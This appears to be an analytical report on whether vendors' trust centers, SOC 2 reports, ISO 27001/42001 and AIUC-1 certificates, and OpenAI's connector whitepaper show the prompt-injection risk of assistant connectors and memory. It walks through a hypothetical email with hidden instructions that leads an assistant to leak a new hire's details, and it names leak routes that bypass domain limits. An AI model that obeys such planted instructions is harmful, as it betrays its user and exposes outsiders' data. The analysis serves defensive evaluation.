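# Enterprise trust centers and admin documentation as substitutes for feature risk reports

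## What would a risk report on a connector or a memory feature contain?

Enterprise AI documentation covers security, privacy and configuration, and AI companies write it for the organizations that buy their products. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all publish a lot of it, because a business assistant can now search a company's files, carry facts from one conversation into the next and send email on an employee's behalf. Feature risk reports, which are much rarer, are published accounts of the risks that one feature adds, how the developer tested for them, what the tests found and what risk remains. An administrator deciding whether to connect the company's mail to an assistant will usually have only the enterprise documentation to go on. Whether it can substitute for a risk report depends on what such a report would have to contain.

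### The documents

A trust center is a vendor's web portal for security and privacy documents, certificates and audit reports. Business customers can, for example, use OpenAI's *Trust Portal* to request an auditor's report on the company's controls (a SOC 2 report) and view its ISO certificates. Both are attestations, which are statements by an independent auditor or certifier that a vendor's controls meet named criteria.

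A security whitepaper goes further into one product area. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) has more than fifty pages on how ChatGPT connects to outside services, with long passages on logins, encryption, permissions and logs. A data-handling page is shorter and mainly covers what the vendor stores, for how long, and whether it trains models on the material. An admin guide explains the admin controls, the settings a customer's administrator uses to decide who may use a feature, what it may do and what the system logs. These categories overlap. For example, OpenAI's whitepaper ends with a setup checklist that could also appear in an admin guide.

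A system card is a developer's published report on the safety tests, safeguards and known risks of a model or product. It is the only one of these documents that is mainly about what the AI system itself might do wrong.

### What connectors and memory add

A connector lets an assistant read from or act in another service, such as email or file storage. (OpenAI has called its connectors "apps" since December 2025.) In the usual arrangement that OpenAI describes, an administrator makes the connector available, and each employee then logs in to the outside service and approves what ChatGPT may see. ChatGPT works within that employee's permissions. When a question requires it, ChatGPT queries the service and retrieves relevant passages, which the model reads as part of the conversation. For some services, OpenAI builds a search index in advance and refreshes it every hour. Customers and outside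 developers can build more connectors with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting assistants to outside tools and data. Some connectors only read, while others allow write actions, such as sending an email or editing a file.

A memory feature keeps information from past conversations and uses it in later ones. According to OpenAI, memory can help ChatGPT decide whether to call on a connected service and how to word the request. The service has no general access to stored memories, but it can receive a remembered detail if the request includes it.

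A connector or memory feature changes what text can reach the model and what the model's output can set off, but not the model itself. The main danger is prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in content that an assistant reads are meant to make it act against its user's wishes. OpenAI's whitepaper refers to a "source-and-sink" view of this problem. The attacker needs a source, which is a place to put text that the model will read, and a sink, which is a way for data to get out or for an action to happen. A pasted document can fool a chatbot that has no connections, but the damage is mostly limited to a bad answer. Once a mailbox is connected, anyone who knows the address can put text in front of the model. The mailbox is also full of private material, and if the connector can send email, it can serve as a sink.

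Memory makes the same problem last longer. Something the user mentioned in March can still leak in June, and a false statement saved to memory can affect answers long after the conversation that produced it.

### Six questions

A risk report on either feature would have to answer these:

1. **What does the feature newly let the system do?** "Connects to your email" is too vague. The answer should separate reading from sending, and actions that a person watches from actions that run overnight.
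2. **Who could come to harm, and how?** Outsiders may attack, users may misuse the feature, and the system may blunder without anyone's ill will. The people harmed may never have used the product, since other people's details fill every inbox.
3. **What did the developer test, and who did the testing?**
4. **What were the results?** For injection the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that achieve their goal. It means little without the attacker's number of tries and the safeguards in place at the time.
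5. **How much does each safeguard reduce the risk?** A list of safeguards doesn't answer this. It takes a measurement with the safeguard on and another with it off, or something close to that.
6. **What risk remains, and why did the developer judge release acceptable?**

These are demanding, and a vendor could object that nobody answers all of them for a single product feature. One document comes close.

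### The ChatGPT agent system card

On July 17, 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a mode of ChatGPT that carries out multi-step tasks on its own virtual computer, and published the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) the same day. The product combined the earlier tools Operator, which uses a web browser by clicking and typing, and deep research, which gathers and writes up information over many steps. It added a terminal for running code and access to connectors. According to the launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), the agent could use connectors to summarize an inbox or find a free hour in a calendar, but it needed the user to log in through its browser before it could act on those sites. OpenAI also acknowledged there that, even with the new safeguards, the product's "overall risk profile is higher".

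OpenAI described three risks specific to the product. An attacker might plant instructions on a web page to steal data from a connector or a logged-in site, trigger an action the user didn't want, or corrupt an answer. OpenAI thought the impact could be greater than in earlier launches because the agent could reach more tools at once. The agent might also make a mistake on its own, such as buying the wrong product or typing private information into an online form. Finally, a user might ask it for something harmful, such as finding personal data about someone.

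OpenAI tested the agent on synthetic cases and on cases built from scenarios that red teamers (people who attack a system before release to find its faults) had found. Several cybersecurity organizations also attacked the agent. OpenAI did not name them, and it withheld the details of their attacks to avoid guiding other attackers. That is a fair reason to withhold the text of an attack, but a weaker one for withholding how many attacks there were and how many worked.

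The card contains these results, among others, for ChatGPT agent and for Operator running on two different models:

| Test (higher is better) | ChatGPT agent | Operator on GPT-4o | Operator on o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disregards planted instructions, text browser | 99.5% | not given | not given |
| Disregards planted instructions, visual browser | 95% | 82% | 89% |
| Resists theft of data already in the conversation | 78% | 75% | 80% |
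| Resists theft of data it would have to go and fetch | 67% | 58% | 75% |
| Asks the user before a relevant action | 91.0% | 90.8% | 92.1% |
| Refuses high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 89% | 92% | 98% |

The test in which the agent has to fetch the data is the closest to an attack on a connector, since an attacker would send the agent to search a mailbox or a shared drive. About a third of those attacks got past the model. On both data-theft tests, the agent did worse than the o3 version of Operator, the product it was about to replace. OpenAI didn't explain the drop. It also didn't say how large the test sets were, so a reader can't tell whether a two-point gap is noise, though a gap of eight or nine points looks less like it. OpenAI did caution that the confirmation test's score understates the true rate, because many of the recorded failures were errors in the test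 itself.

Some checks were very small. Testers gave the agent eight tasks with a high risk of sharing sensitive data by mistake, and it passed all eight. An agent that fails 30% of such tasks would still have about a 6% chance of passing all eight.

The card's answers are weakest on safeguards. OpenAI states that the injection scores cover only the model's behavior, not the protections around it. Those included automated monitors and filters, requests for the user's confirmation, limits on the terminal's network access, and a "Watch Mode" that pauses the agent on sensitive sites when the user looks away. OpenAI also switched off ChatGPT's memory for the agent at launch, to keep injected instructions from drawing data out of it. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in an MIT catalogue of agent products, also records this. For anyone evaluating memory as a feature, that decision may be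 the most useful disclosure in the card, because it shows that OpenAI considered the combination of memory, web access and connectors.

OpenAI reported that the agent asked for confirmation in 100% of test cases involving financial transactions or changes to permissions, and in 99.9% of those involving high-stakes messages. These figures don't measure how often a user who is asked to confirm stops an attack. There is no figure for how much the monitors, the filters, Watch Mode or the absence of memory helped, or for the combined effect of all the layers. The attack success rate against the finished product might have been far below a third, but nobody outside OpenAI could know.

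The chapters on biological weapons in the same card come much nearer to the standard. OpenAI treated the agent as "High" capability in biology under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on risks of severe harm, and that designation led to a fuller set of tests. On hard prompts from red teamers with relevant doctorates, the model alone gave a safe response 87.9% of the time. Two filters backed up the model. The first caught 96% of biology-related content, and the second caught 83.8% of the dangerous material in a difficult test set. Among outside testers, the UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks, all of which OpenAI says it patched. The testing group FAR.AI found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours and warned that relying heavily on one monitoring layer could make it a single point of failure.

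OpenAI also had people with no biology background take timed quizzes on producing two dangerous agents, one quiz with ordinary search tools and one with ChatGPT agent. With ChatGPT agent, average scores rose from 44.7% to 50.5% for one dangerous agent and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% for the other. The study was only large enough to detect a big effect, so it can't rule out a modest one. But the design also suits a connector. A vendor could run the same tasks and attacks with the connector on and off, and report the difference.

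OpenAI also treated remaining risk differently for biology and prompt injection. For biology, it listed the remaining risks, including unknown jailbreaks and harmful details that might appear briefly in the agent's visible working before a filter blocked the answer. It argued that each risk was small enough, and an internal advisory group reviewed a longer, unpublished version of the evidence. The card contains no such argument for prompt injection. The closest OpenAI came was in the launch post, where it told users to weigh the tradeoffs themselves and disconnect connectors they didn't need for a task.

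OpenAI produced most of a feature risk report under the pressure of a product launch, so such a report is possible. Its coverage of prompt injection fell short, but the method it used in the biology chapters could be applied there too.

### What accompanied later launches

OpenAI's later agent products came with less risk documentation. *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (October 21, 2025) announced a web browser, since deprecated, with ChatGPT's memory built in, an optional store of "browser memories" about the sites a person visits, and an agent mode. OpenAI named new risks from the agent's access to logged-in sites and browsing history. It listed restrictions, such as a bar on downloading files or running code in the browser, and said the safeguards would not stop every attack. For testing, it cited the ChatGPT agent card and "thousands of hours" of red-teaming, a total that does not appear in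 the card. A search on December 4, 2026 found no system card for Atlas itself.

A risk report should examine what changed when the agent moved into Atlas. There is a case for relying on the older card, because the agent has the same origins and many protections presumably carried over, but the card's tests, from July 2025, covered an agent on a remote computer with memory switched off. Atlas put the agent into the user's own browser, alongside a record of the sites that user had visited.

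In April 2026, OpenAI introduced workspace agents, which have memory and connected tools. Teams can share them, run them on a schedule and call them from Slack. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) has one sentence on prompt injection, which says that built-in safeguards help. It gives no test figures and mentions no system card.

ChatGPT Work followed on July 9, 2026. It can work for hours across a user's connected apps and files, and on a desktop it can click and type in other programs in the background. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) covers the new abilities at length, includes a section on governance for administrators, and describes "auto-review", in which OpenAI's models check important actions before they happen. The post gives no measurement of how well auto-review works and does not mention prompt injection. A search on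 December 4, 2026 found no system card for ChatGPT Work. The underlying model, GPT-5.6, does have a card with prompt-injection tests, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

OpenAI posts its system cards on its *Deployment safety* page. On November 24, 2026, the page showed eight entries, none named for an agent product. This is weak evidence, because those were only the most recent entries. All of these launches also come from one company's line of agents, so they don't show what OpenAI published with its separate launches of connectors and memory, or what Anthropic and Google published with theirs.

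### A message with hidden instructions

Suppose an employee asks an assistant with access to her mail to collect everything in the day's messages about a new hire. One message comes from outside the company and looks like a routine compliance notice, but it includes instructions for the assistant. The sender writes that the assistant is already authorized to retrieve employee profiles and directs it to submit the name and address it finds to a "validation system", which the sender controls. The model receives these instructions in the same stream of text as the employee's request. If the model follows them, it opens a second message, copies the new hire's details and sends them to the outsider, even though the new hire has never used the assistant.

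OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes an attack of this pattern on ChatGPT, which outside researchers reported in 2025 and which worked half the time in testing. An administrator can restrict the assistant's outgoing mail to approved domains, a setting that OpenAI presents in the whitepaper as a defense against this sort of leak. The setting would stop the assistant from emailing the address to a stranger, but not from sending it in a web request. To prevent that, OpenAI relies on separate controls that block untrusted links.

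## What do SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates establish?

In a SOC 2 report, an independent auditor gives an opinion on whether a vendor's controls worked as the vendor described them. In an ISO certificate, a certifier confirms that the vendor runs a management system (a set of policies, duties and routines) that meets a published standard. Both help the administrator who has to decide about the mail connector, since she can't inspect the vendor's servers or interview its staff. But she probably won't learn from either how often the assistant would obey the message about the new hire.

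### How a SOC 2 examination works

The AICPA, the professional body for accountants in the United States, sets the rules for SOC 2 examinations. An examination starts from the vendor's description of its system, which explains what the service is and how it runs. The AICPA has nine criteria for this description. *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports* (2019), a summary by the audit firm Plante Moran, highlights two of them, which require the vendor to state its main commitments to customers and to disclose system incidents. According to Linford & Co, another audit firm, management is responsible for the description, but the auditor often writes it for management to review. Management also signs a statement that the description is accurate and that the controls worked.

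The auditor judges the controls against the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), which has a category for each of the five subjects in its title. Thirty-three criteria apply to every category, and an examination of security alone needs no others. These criteria are broad, and the AICPA doesn't define the controls, as Colby points out in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* (2023). Criterion CC6.7, for example, requires a company to restrict the movement of information to authorized users and processes, but the company chooses how. The AICPA lists "points of focus" under each criterion, such as encryption or tools that prevent data loss, but the auditor doesn't have to assess whether a company addresses each one. The AICPA revised these points in 2022 and left the criteria unchanged.

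Many of the criteria include the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives". In a SOC 2 examination, those objectives are the vendor's commitments to customers and the requirements its system must meet to keep them. Commitments can appear in contracts, service agreements or public statements. The vendor's own promises therefore set much of the standard that the auditor applies. If it promises to keep customers' files confidential, it needs controls that give reasonable assurance of that. An auditor can hold a vendor to less if it warns customers that its safeguards won't stop every attack, as OpenAI did when it launched Atlas.

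A SOC 2 Type 1 report contains the auditor's opinion on whether the vendor's controls were suitably designed as of a single date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also examines whether the controls operated effectively over a period, often six or twelve months, and describes the tests and their results. A Type 2 report is much stronger evidence, because a company can design a good procedure and then neglect it.

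For a control that runs many times, auditors usually test a sample. Suppose a vendor promises to cancel departing employees' access within a day, and 600 people leave during the year. The auditor might check 25 of them. If the vendor missed its deadline in 5% of all cases, the sample would still have a better than one-in-four chance of containing no misses. The auditor reports any miss found as an exception, but can still give a favorable overall opinion if the controls gave reasonable assurance in the auditor's judgment. A customer should therefore read the test results as well as the opinion.

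Sampling suits routine failures like that one, but it is a poor test for prompt injection because an attacker can keep rewording the message until one version works. A clean sample of ordinary traffic would reveal very little about that version.

The vendor also leaves some controls to its customers. The AICPA expects vendors to tell outside users which controls they are responsible for, and SOC 2 reports usually list these as "complementary user entity controls". For a mail connector, they might include deciding which employees get it and restricting outgoing mail to approved domains. If a customer leaves that restriction off, data could leak even though every control the auditor tested worked. The examination may also exclude suppliers' controls. *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (Blanco and Best, 2022) notes that management may use a "carve-out" method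 for services it buys from others. A vendor that does this with its cloud host leaves the host's controls out of the examination.

### The mail attack under the SOC 2 criteria

The hidden instructions could work even if every audited control operated as described. The criteria below are the most relevant to the attack. The controls beside them are hypothetical but ordinary.

| Criterion | What it requires | How a control could work and the attack still succeed |
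|---|---|---|
| CC6.3 | Access according to role, with no more than a person needs | The assistant opens only mail that the employee may open, which includes the message with the new hire's details |
| CC6.6 | Protection against threats from outside the system | Firewalls keep intruders out, but the attacker's message arrives as ordinary mail |
| CC6.7 | Limits on who and what may send information out | The vendor encrypts data in transit and offers a domain restriction, which the customer has left off |
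| CC6.8 | Prevention or detection of malicious software | The scanner finds no malicious code, because the instructions are in plain English |
| CC7.2 | Monitoring for anomalies that may indicate malicious acts | The logs show a search and an outgoing message, both normal for this employee |

Better controls under the same criteria might stop the attack. Under CC6.7, a vendor could block the assistant from sending data to any address or link the user hasn't approved. Under CC7.2, it could run a monitor that looks for instructions inside retrieved mail. An auditor would test whether the block was in force, or whether the monitor ran throughout the period and its alerts reached someone. But none of the common criteria requires an attack success rate, so the vendor could pass with a monitor that misses half of all attacks.

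There is a good argument that SOC 2 already covers prompt injection, even though its criteria don't mention AI. CC3.2 requires a company to identify and analyze the risks to its objectives. Those objectives include its promises to customers, so anything that could leak a customer's mail counts as a risk. Its points of focus include malicious acts, threats from outside parties, and the likelihood and impact of each threat. CC3.4 adds changes that could affect the company's controls, such as new technology, and CC5.1 requires controls that help reduce risks to acceptable levels. OpenAI has written publicly about prompt injection for more than a year, so an auditor would have reason to object if the company's risk assessment omitted it. On this reading, the AICPA doesn't need a special criterion for assistants any more than it needs one for each new kind of computer virus.

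This argument is right about what an auditor could ask, but customers get less assurance than it suggests, because management largely decides how much risk is acceptable and the points of focus are optional. The auditor could confirm that the company held a risk review, rated prompt injection as serious and assigned a monitor to it, even if nobody had tested the product by attacking it. Vendors restrict who can read the report, but a customer with access can at least check whether the system description and the tests mention prompt injection, which helps show how broadly the auditor read the criteria.

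Processing integrity, an optional SOC 2 category, fits the mail attack better than any of the common criteria. The AICPA defines it as processing that is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorized. It covers whether systems do their intended job free from, among other things, "unauthorized or inadvertent manipulation". An assistant that carries out an outsider's orders fails that description. However, OpenAI lists only security, availability, confidentiality and privacy for its latest SOC 2 report, so the report contains no opinion on processing integrity. OpenAI may have left it out because no vendor could easily promise that a language model's output will be accurate.

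### ISO 27001 and ISO 42001

ISO 27001 is a standard for managing information security. A company seeking certification assesses its own security risks, chooses controls and writes a statement of applicability, which explains why it included or excluded each control. A certifier then checks whether the company's management system conforms to the standard. OpenAI's certificate covers its API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, and its Trust Portal lists an "ISO SoA", which is presumably this statement. A customer can learn from it which security controls OpenAI considers necessary. Unlike a Type 2 SOC 2 report, an ISO certificate doesn't come with a list of the auditor's tests and their results.

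ISO 42001 applies the same approach to AI. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023) is written for organizations that develop, provide or use AI systems. It sets requirements for assessing and treating AI risks and for carrying out an "AI system impact assessment". ISO defines this as a formal, documented process for identifying, evaluating and addressing an AI system's impacts on individuals, groups and societies. That definition includes outsiders such as the new hire. SOC 2's privacy criteria also concern people whose data a company holds, but they mainly cover how the company handles that data.

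The assessment has to cover more than the intended use. IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, from an association of privacy professionals, explains that it must also include deployment and any "foreseeable misuse". ISMS.online's *A.5 Assessing Impacts of AI Systems*, by a seller of compliance software, lists what the company should write down:

- the intended use and any foreseeable misuse
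- the positive and negative impacts
- the measures taken against possible failures
- the groups of people affected
- how complex the system is
- what human oversight does to reduce harm

The company has to keep the results.

In May 2025, ISO published separate guidance on how to do such an assessment. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025) has sections on the deployment environment, the people affected, system failures, foreseeable misuse and measures against harm. ISO (2025) recommends assessing a system throughout its life, from design to monitoring after release, and updating the assessment as needed. A company that followed this advice would reassess an assistant when it added a mail connector, and perhaps again when it let the connector send mail.

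An honest impact assessment of the mail connector would largely answer the first two of the six questions, what the feature newly allows and who could be harmed. It would also list safeguards. ISMS.online's summary mentions no requirement to report attack success rates or measure what each safeguard achieves, although a company could include both. In a note to its definition of "control", ISO warns that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

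The company also sets the scope of its AI management system, though the standard requires it to consider its circumstances and the needs of interested parties, and to document the scope. Since the impact assessment is about an "AI system", a vendor might treat an assistant with all its connectors and its memory as one system and write a single assessment. That could be reasonable if the assessment examined how the connectors and memory work in combination, but it could also give the mail connector only one line in a long table.

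Anthropic's ISO 42001 certificate is an example of what an outsider gets to see. In its January announcement of the certificate, Anthropic (2025) wrote that its trust center would offer the certificate, an overview of the standard and an explanation of what it involves, but did not mention an impact assessment. The announcement names the certifier, Schellman Compliance, and lists "rigorous testing and monitoring" among the key elements of the framework, but gives no results. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), an entry in an industry body's public registry, adds little beyond the name of the standard and a date.

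Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2025) describes such certifications as "independent validation of our risk frameworks". That is fair if one reads "frameworks" strictly. A reader can infer that a certifier examined Anthropic's process for assessing AI impacts and found that it met the standard, but not which features Anthropic assessed, what it found, or whether anyone considered memory and a mail connector together.

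OpenAI's public compliance list has no column for ISO 42001, and the overview on its Trust Portal doesn't mention the standard. OpenAI may still assess impacts, since a company can do that without a certificate.

### Products, features and dates

That list, OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), is a table of eight enterprise products against three audit programs: SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 27701 (a privacy standard). Version 1.0, dated July 28, 2026, has ticks in all three columns for ChatGPT Enterprise, three versions of ChatGPT for education and healthcare, the API, and Codex (OpenAI's assistant for coding and other work). ChatGPT Business and OpenAI Presence, a platform for running voice and chat agents, have two ticks each. A blank means the product is out of scope or the program doesn't apply. Connectors, memory and the Atlas browser don't have their own rows.

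A tick in OpenAI's matrix means that certain controls apply to a product, such as controls on staff access or software changes, not that an auditor examined each feature. OpenAI explains that a product is in scope when "it is covered by the controls assessed under that framework". An audit of ChatGPT Enterprise arguably includes connectors and memory because they are parts of the product, and the matrix gives this some support, since OpenAI describes ChatGPT Business there as having "apps for company tools". But to find out whether the auditor looked at connectors at all, a customer would need the system description inside the SOC 2 report.

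The dates a SOC 2 report covers also limit what it can establish. OpenAI's latest report covers July 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026, and the previous one covered the first half of 2025, so there is no gap between them. ChatGPT agent came out about two weeks into the latest period, and workspace agents came out in its last three months. ChatGPT Work launched on July 9, 2026, nine days after the period ended, so the auditor's tests can't show how any control worked on it once customers were using it.

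Criterion CC8.1 requires a company to authorize, test and approve changes to its software. If the auditor found that OpenAI did so for a year, a customer has some reason to expect the same for a product released the following week. OpenAI could therefore argue that although every audit covers a past period, the same procedures apply to new features. But a change can pass all its software tests and still leave the assistant vulnerable to hidden instructions if the tests didn't include any.

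OpenAI tells business customers in *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* that independent third parties red-team its "infrastructure". Those tests can reveal whether an intruder could break into OpenAI's servers. The mail attack involves no break-in, so a good result would be only indirectly relevant to it.

Anthropic publishes a shorter list, with no matrix. For commercial products "such as" Claude for Work and its API, it names SOC 2 Type 1 and Type 2 reports, ISO 27001, ISO 42001 and a configuration for customers subject to HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. A customer can't tell from this list whether the audits covered Claude in a browser or in Slack. OpenAI is clearer about which products its auditors covered, but Anthropic holds a certificate for the standard that comes closest to requiring a risk report. Customers of either company have to request further documents to learn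 whether the audits covered a particular connector.

### Certificates for AI agents

A newer certificate, AIUC-1, is specifically for AI agents and requires tests of how they behave. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. According to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, an assessment by the security executive Zeltser, the certificate has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society.

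Several of these requirements apply directly to the mail attack. Cloud Security Alliance says the security area includes adversarial testing and safeguards against prompt injection. The reliability area requires safeguards that stop the agent from using its tools to take unauthorized actions or reach restricted information. *What is AIUC-1*, by the consultancy CompliancePoint, says outside experts must evaluate the agent's use of tools every three months. A competent tester would very likely try something like the mail attack.

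The schedule also suits the products better, because AIUC runs technical tests every quarter between annual audits. If a vendor added a write action in the spring, someone outside the company would test the agent again before the next annual audit.

Zeltser questions how much AIUC-1 lets the vendor decide. It doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses what to certify, including which tools and data flows. A vendor could certify an agent that reads mail and sell one that also sends it. The vendor also chooses its auditor, and audit firms compete for repeat business. SOC 2 has the same problem. Zeltser also cautions that a vendor can sometimes meet a requirement in the safety and society areas with documents alone.

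Zeltser's biggest concern is AIUC itself. It writes the criteria, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. It also accredits the auditors, whereas the certifiers for ISO 42001 answer to outside accreditation bodies. He compares this to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that a careless certificate would cost them money, because they would have to cover losses from the agents they insure. The strength of that incentive depends on how much insurance AIUC has sold on the agents it certifies.

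Even so, an AIUC-1 audit report could contain more of what the administrator needs than SOC 2 or ISO 42001 requires. Fin, which sells customer-service agents, says in its glossary entry *AIUC-1 Certification* that a certified company receives a certificate, an audit report with test results, and a badge for its trust center or sales material. Of the three, only the badge is clearly meant for display. For anyone who obtains the report, Zeltser recommends checking which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and asking for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

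Little public information is available about individual holders. The Cloud Security Alliance runs a program called STAR for AI and lists AI certificates from other schemes in its STAR registry. Anthropic's entry records its ISO 42001 certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Ada* records an AIUC-1 certificate for Ada, which makes customer-service agents, and explains that certification involves quarterly red-teaming. *AIUC-1 explained*, from the recruitment platform PowerToFly, reports that the coding assistant Cursor earned the certificate after thousands of tests in about a dozen risk categories. That is more detail than most ISO announcements offer, but the number of tests means little without the number of failures. Neither OpenAI's matrix nor Anthropic's list includes AIUC-1.

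## What do vendors' connector documents say about risk?

OpenAI's main document on connector security, the *App Security Whitepaper*, covers passwords and encryption but also warns that a model might destroy data by mistake and that an outside developer might build a misleading interface. It gives no figures for how often attacks succeed, and parts of it no longer match the product. The latest edition found dates from June 2026. By November 30, 2026, a shorter OpenAI help article, *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, described different approval settings and fewer kinds of connector. Both documents are from OpenAI, and Anthropic and Google may tell their customers more about connectors, or less.

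### What fills the 53 pages

The whitepaper's pages divide roughly as follows:

| Subject | Pages | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Overview, types of connector, plugins | 1–8 | 8 |
| Sign-in and tokens | 9–17 | 9 |
| Limits on traffic to outside services | 18 | 1 |
| Admin controls | 19–25 | 7 |
| Data handling and encryption, including half a page on prompt injection | 26–33 | 8 |
| Compliance and logs | 34–38 | 5 |
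| Connectors with their own interface | 39–41 | 3 |
| Setup advice and checklist | 42–47 | 6 |
| Links and revision history | 48–53 | 6 |

Most of the whitepaper is about who can access the data and how OpenAI stores it. The main passage on prompt injection is two paragraphs under the heading "Threat Mitigations" on page 31. Two sample log entries take up a page each. Page counts are a crude measure, since some pages hold little more than a diagram, and several controls described elsewhere also make prompt injection harder or less damaging.

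The documentation gives the most space to sign-in. When an employee approves the connection to her mailbox, the mail provider issues a token, a string of characters that gives access to her account, so ChatGPT never receives her password. OpenAI encrypts and stores a long-lived token, which it uses to get short-lived ones. It keeps each short-lived token in memory while a request runs and discards it almost immediately afterwards.

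OpenAI also keeps these tokens out of the model's input. This helps defend against prompt injection, because the model can't reveal a token it never received. But the outsider who wants the new hire's address only needs the assistant to use the token for him, which it does whenever the model searches the mailbox.

Encryption has a similar limit, because the assistant has to read a message in plain text to answer a question about it. Encryption does protect the company's mail from someone who breaks into OpenAI's storage or intercepts the connection. Customers can also hold the master keys themselves and withdraw them to make the stored data unreadable.

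### A control that fits the mail attack

Pages 28 and 29 are the most useful for the mail attack. They cover what OpenAI calls parameter constraints, which are rules about what the model may put into a request to a connector. The restriction on outgoing mail is one such rule, and OpenAI gives another example that limits email search to messages from approved senders.

The two rules would block the attack at two points. A search limited to approved senders wouldn't return the fake compliance notice, because it comes from an unknown sender. If the instructions arrived some other way, the restriction on outgoing mail would still apply. OpenAI says the system enforces these rules deterministically, so the protection doesn't depend on the model recognizing a trick.

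A rule that limits search to approved senders would make it nearly useless to a recruiter or salesperson, who works mostly with mail from strangers. Each rule also covers only one kind of action. OpenAI lists a separate rule for sharing files from Google Drive, so if an administrator restricts only outgoing mail, data could still leave through shared files.

OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, a help page for users, states that ChatGPT may use information from a connector when it writes web search queries. Some of this is harmless and useful, such as when an employee asks for news about a client whose name appears in her mail. But it also means that private details can leave through a search as well as through a message, a route the whitepaper doesn't mention.

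OpenAI marks parameter constraints as optional in its setup checklist. The November help article on admin controls describes several other restrictions in detail but doesn't mention parameter constraints. An administrator who worked only from that article could configure every setting in it without learning that she could restrict whom the assistant writes to.

### Two paragraphs on prompt injection

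In the first of the two paragraphs on page 31, OpenAI says it trains its models to put instructions from trusted sources, such as OpenAI itself and the developer of a product, above anything they find in a document. It also trains and evaluates them on large numbers of artificial attacks, including some that disguise the malicious instructions or place them inside credible content. OpenAI claims these measures have "measurably increased resistance" to prompt injection and jailbreaking, with no loss of performance.

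The claim implies that OpenAI has measurements, but the whitepaper doesn't include any. The wording would fit a fall in the attack success rate from 60% to 40% or from 2% to 1%. An administrator might reasonably connect the company's mail at 1% but refuse at 40%.

The second paragraph lists protections in the product around the model, including link blocking, approval requests and monitoring. OpenAI cites AgentFlayer, a publicized chain of prompt-injection attacks, and writes that monitors and other tools "can" mitigate such prompts. It doesn't report what share of AgentFlayer-style attacks still got through, so readers can't tell whether the tools work reliably.

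OpenAI has a plausible reason to leave figures out. The whitepaper covers many connectors and several products, and customers can choose between models that OpenAI replaces every few months, so any figure would soon be out of date. System cards are a better place for results that belong to one model, and OpenAI has published prompt-injection scores in them. The whitepaper could direct readers to those cards, but none of the 19 links in its appendix leads to one. The links cover subjects such as encryption keys, network addresses and OpenAI's suppliers.

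The help article covers this subject much more briefly, but in it OpenAI says that its testing, monitoring and other safeguards "do not eliminate third-party or prompt-injection risk". The whitepaper has no warning that direct. OpenAI ends the discussion there by assuring readers that it anticipates these vulnerabilities in its designs and rapidly mitigates them. The plain warning is more useful to administrators, even though it doesn't tell them how much risk remains.

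### Custom connectors

OpenAI is most specific about risk when other companies' software is involved. A customer can use MCP to connect ChatGPT to a server that the customer or another company runs. OpenAI calls the result an "MCP custom app" and says it does not vet or certify these apps. It advises customers to connect only to servers they know and fully trust.

The whitepaper consistently distinguishes OpenAI's own systems from these outside servers. Once ChatGPT sends data to a custom connector, OpenAI no longer controls how long anyone keeps it or where. A company that has paid to keep its data in Europe must treat anything it sends this way as shared with an outsider. The warning is useful because employees see both kinds of connector in the same chat window.

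OpenAI also names four dangers of Developer Mode, the setting that customers use to add custom connectors:

- An attacker may use prompt injection.
- The model may make a mistake during a write action and lose data.
- A malicious server may try to extract information.
- A misleading interface may encourage the user to do something unsafe.

The second and fourth risks go beyond what security documents usually cover under data protection. The second can occur without an attacker. The fourth involves widgets, OpenAI's term for forms, maps and other displays that a developer can place inside the conversation. A widget might put a reassuring label on a button that shares a confidential file.

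Widgets can also send the model short messages, which OpenAI calls "whispers", that don't appear as a turn in the conversation. An ordinary whisper might tell the model which filter the user has selected. A hostile developer could presumably use one to give the model instructions that the user can't see. OpenAI treats whispers as untrusted input, monitors them and doesn't let them carry out actions directly, although the model can still act after reading one. These limits are sensible, but OpenAI reports no test of them.

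The whitepaper warns about model mistakes only for Developer Mode, but the warning should also cover OpenAI's standard connectors. They can also edit files and send messages, and the same model determines what to edit or send. With either kind of connector, the model could misinterpret an employee's request and delete the wrong draft.

OpenAI words the danger more strongly for software developers than for readers of its whitepaper. *Developer mode*, a page of OpenAI's technical documentation, calls the feature "powerful but dangerous". A very similar sentence in the whitepaper calls it only "powerful". The whitepaper then lists much the same dangers, so leaving out "dangerous" removes little information, but its readers are often the people deciding whether to allow the feature.

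### When ChatGPT asks for approval

Many of these protections rely on a person who sees a proposed action and can refuse it. On page 15 of the whitepaper, OpenAI writes that it designed write operations through custom connectors to "always require explicit user confirmation". On page 22, it extends this promise to external write actions in general. But on page 24, it describes settings that let an administrator require approval only for important or sensitive actions, or permit broader use with other protections in place. The whitepaper therefore conflicts with itself as well as with the help article.

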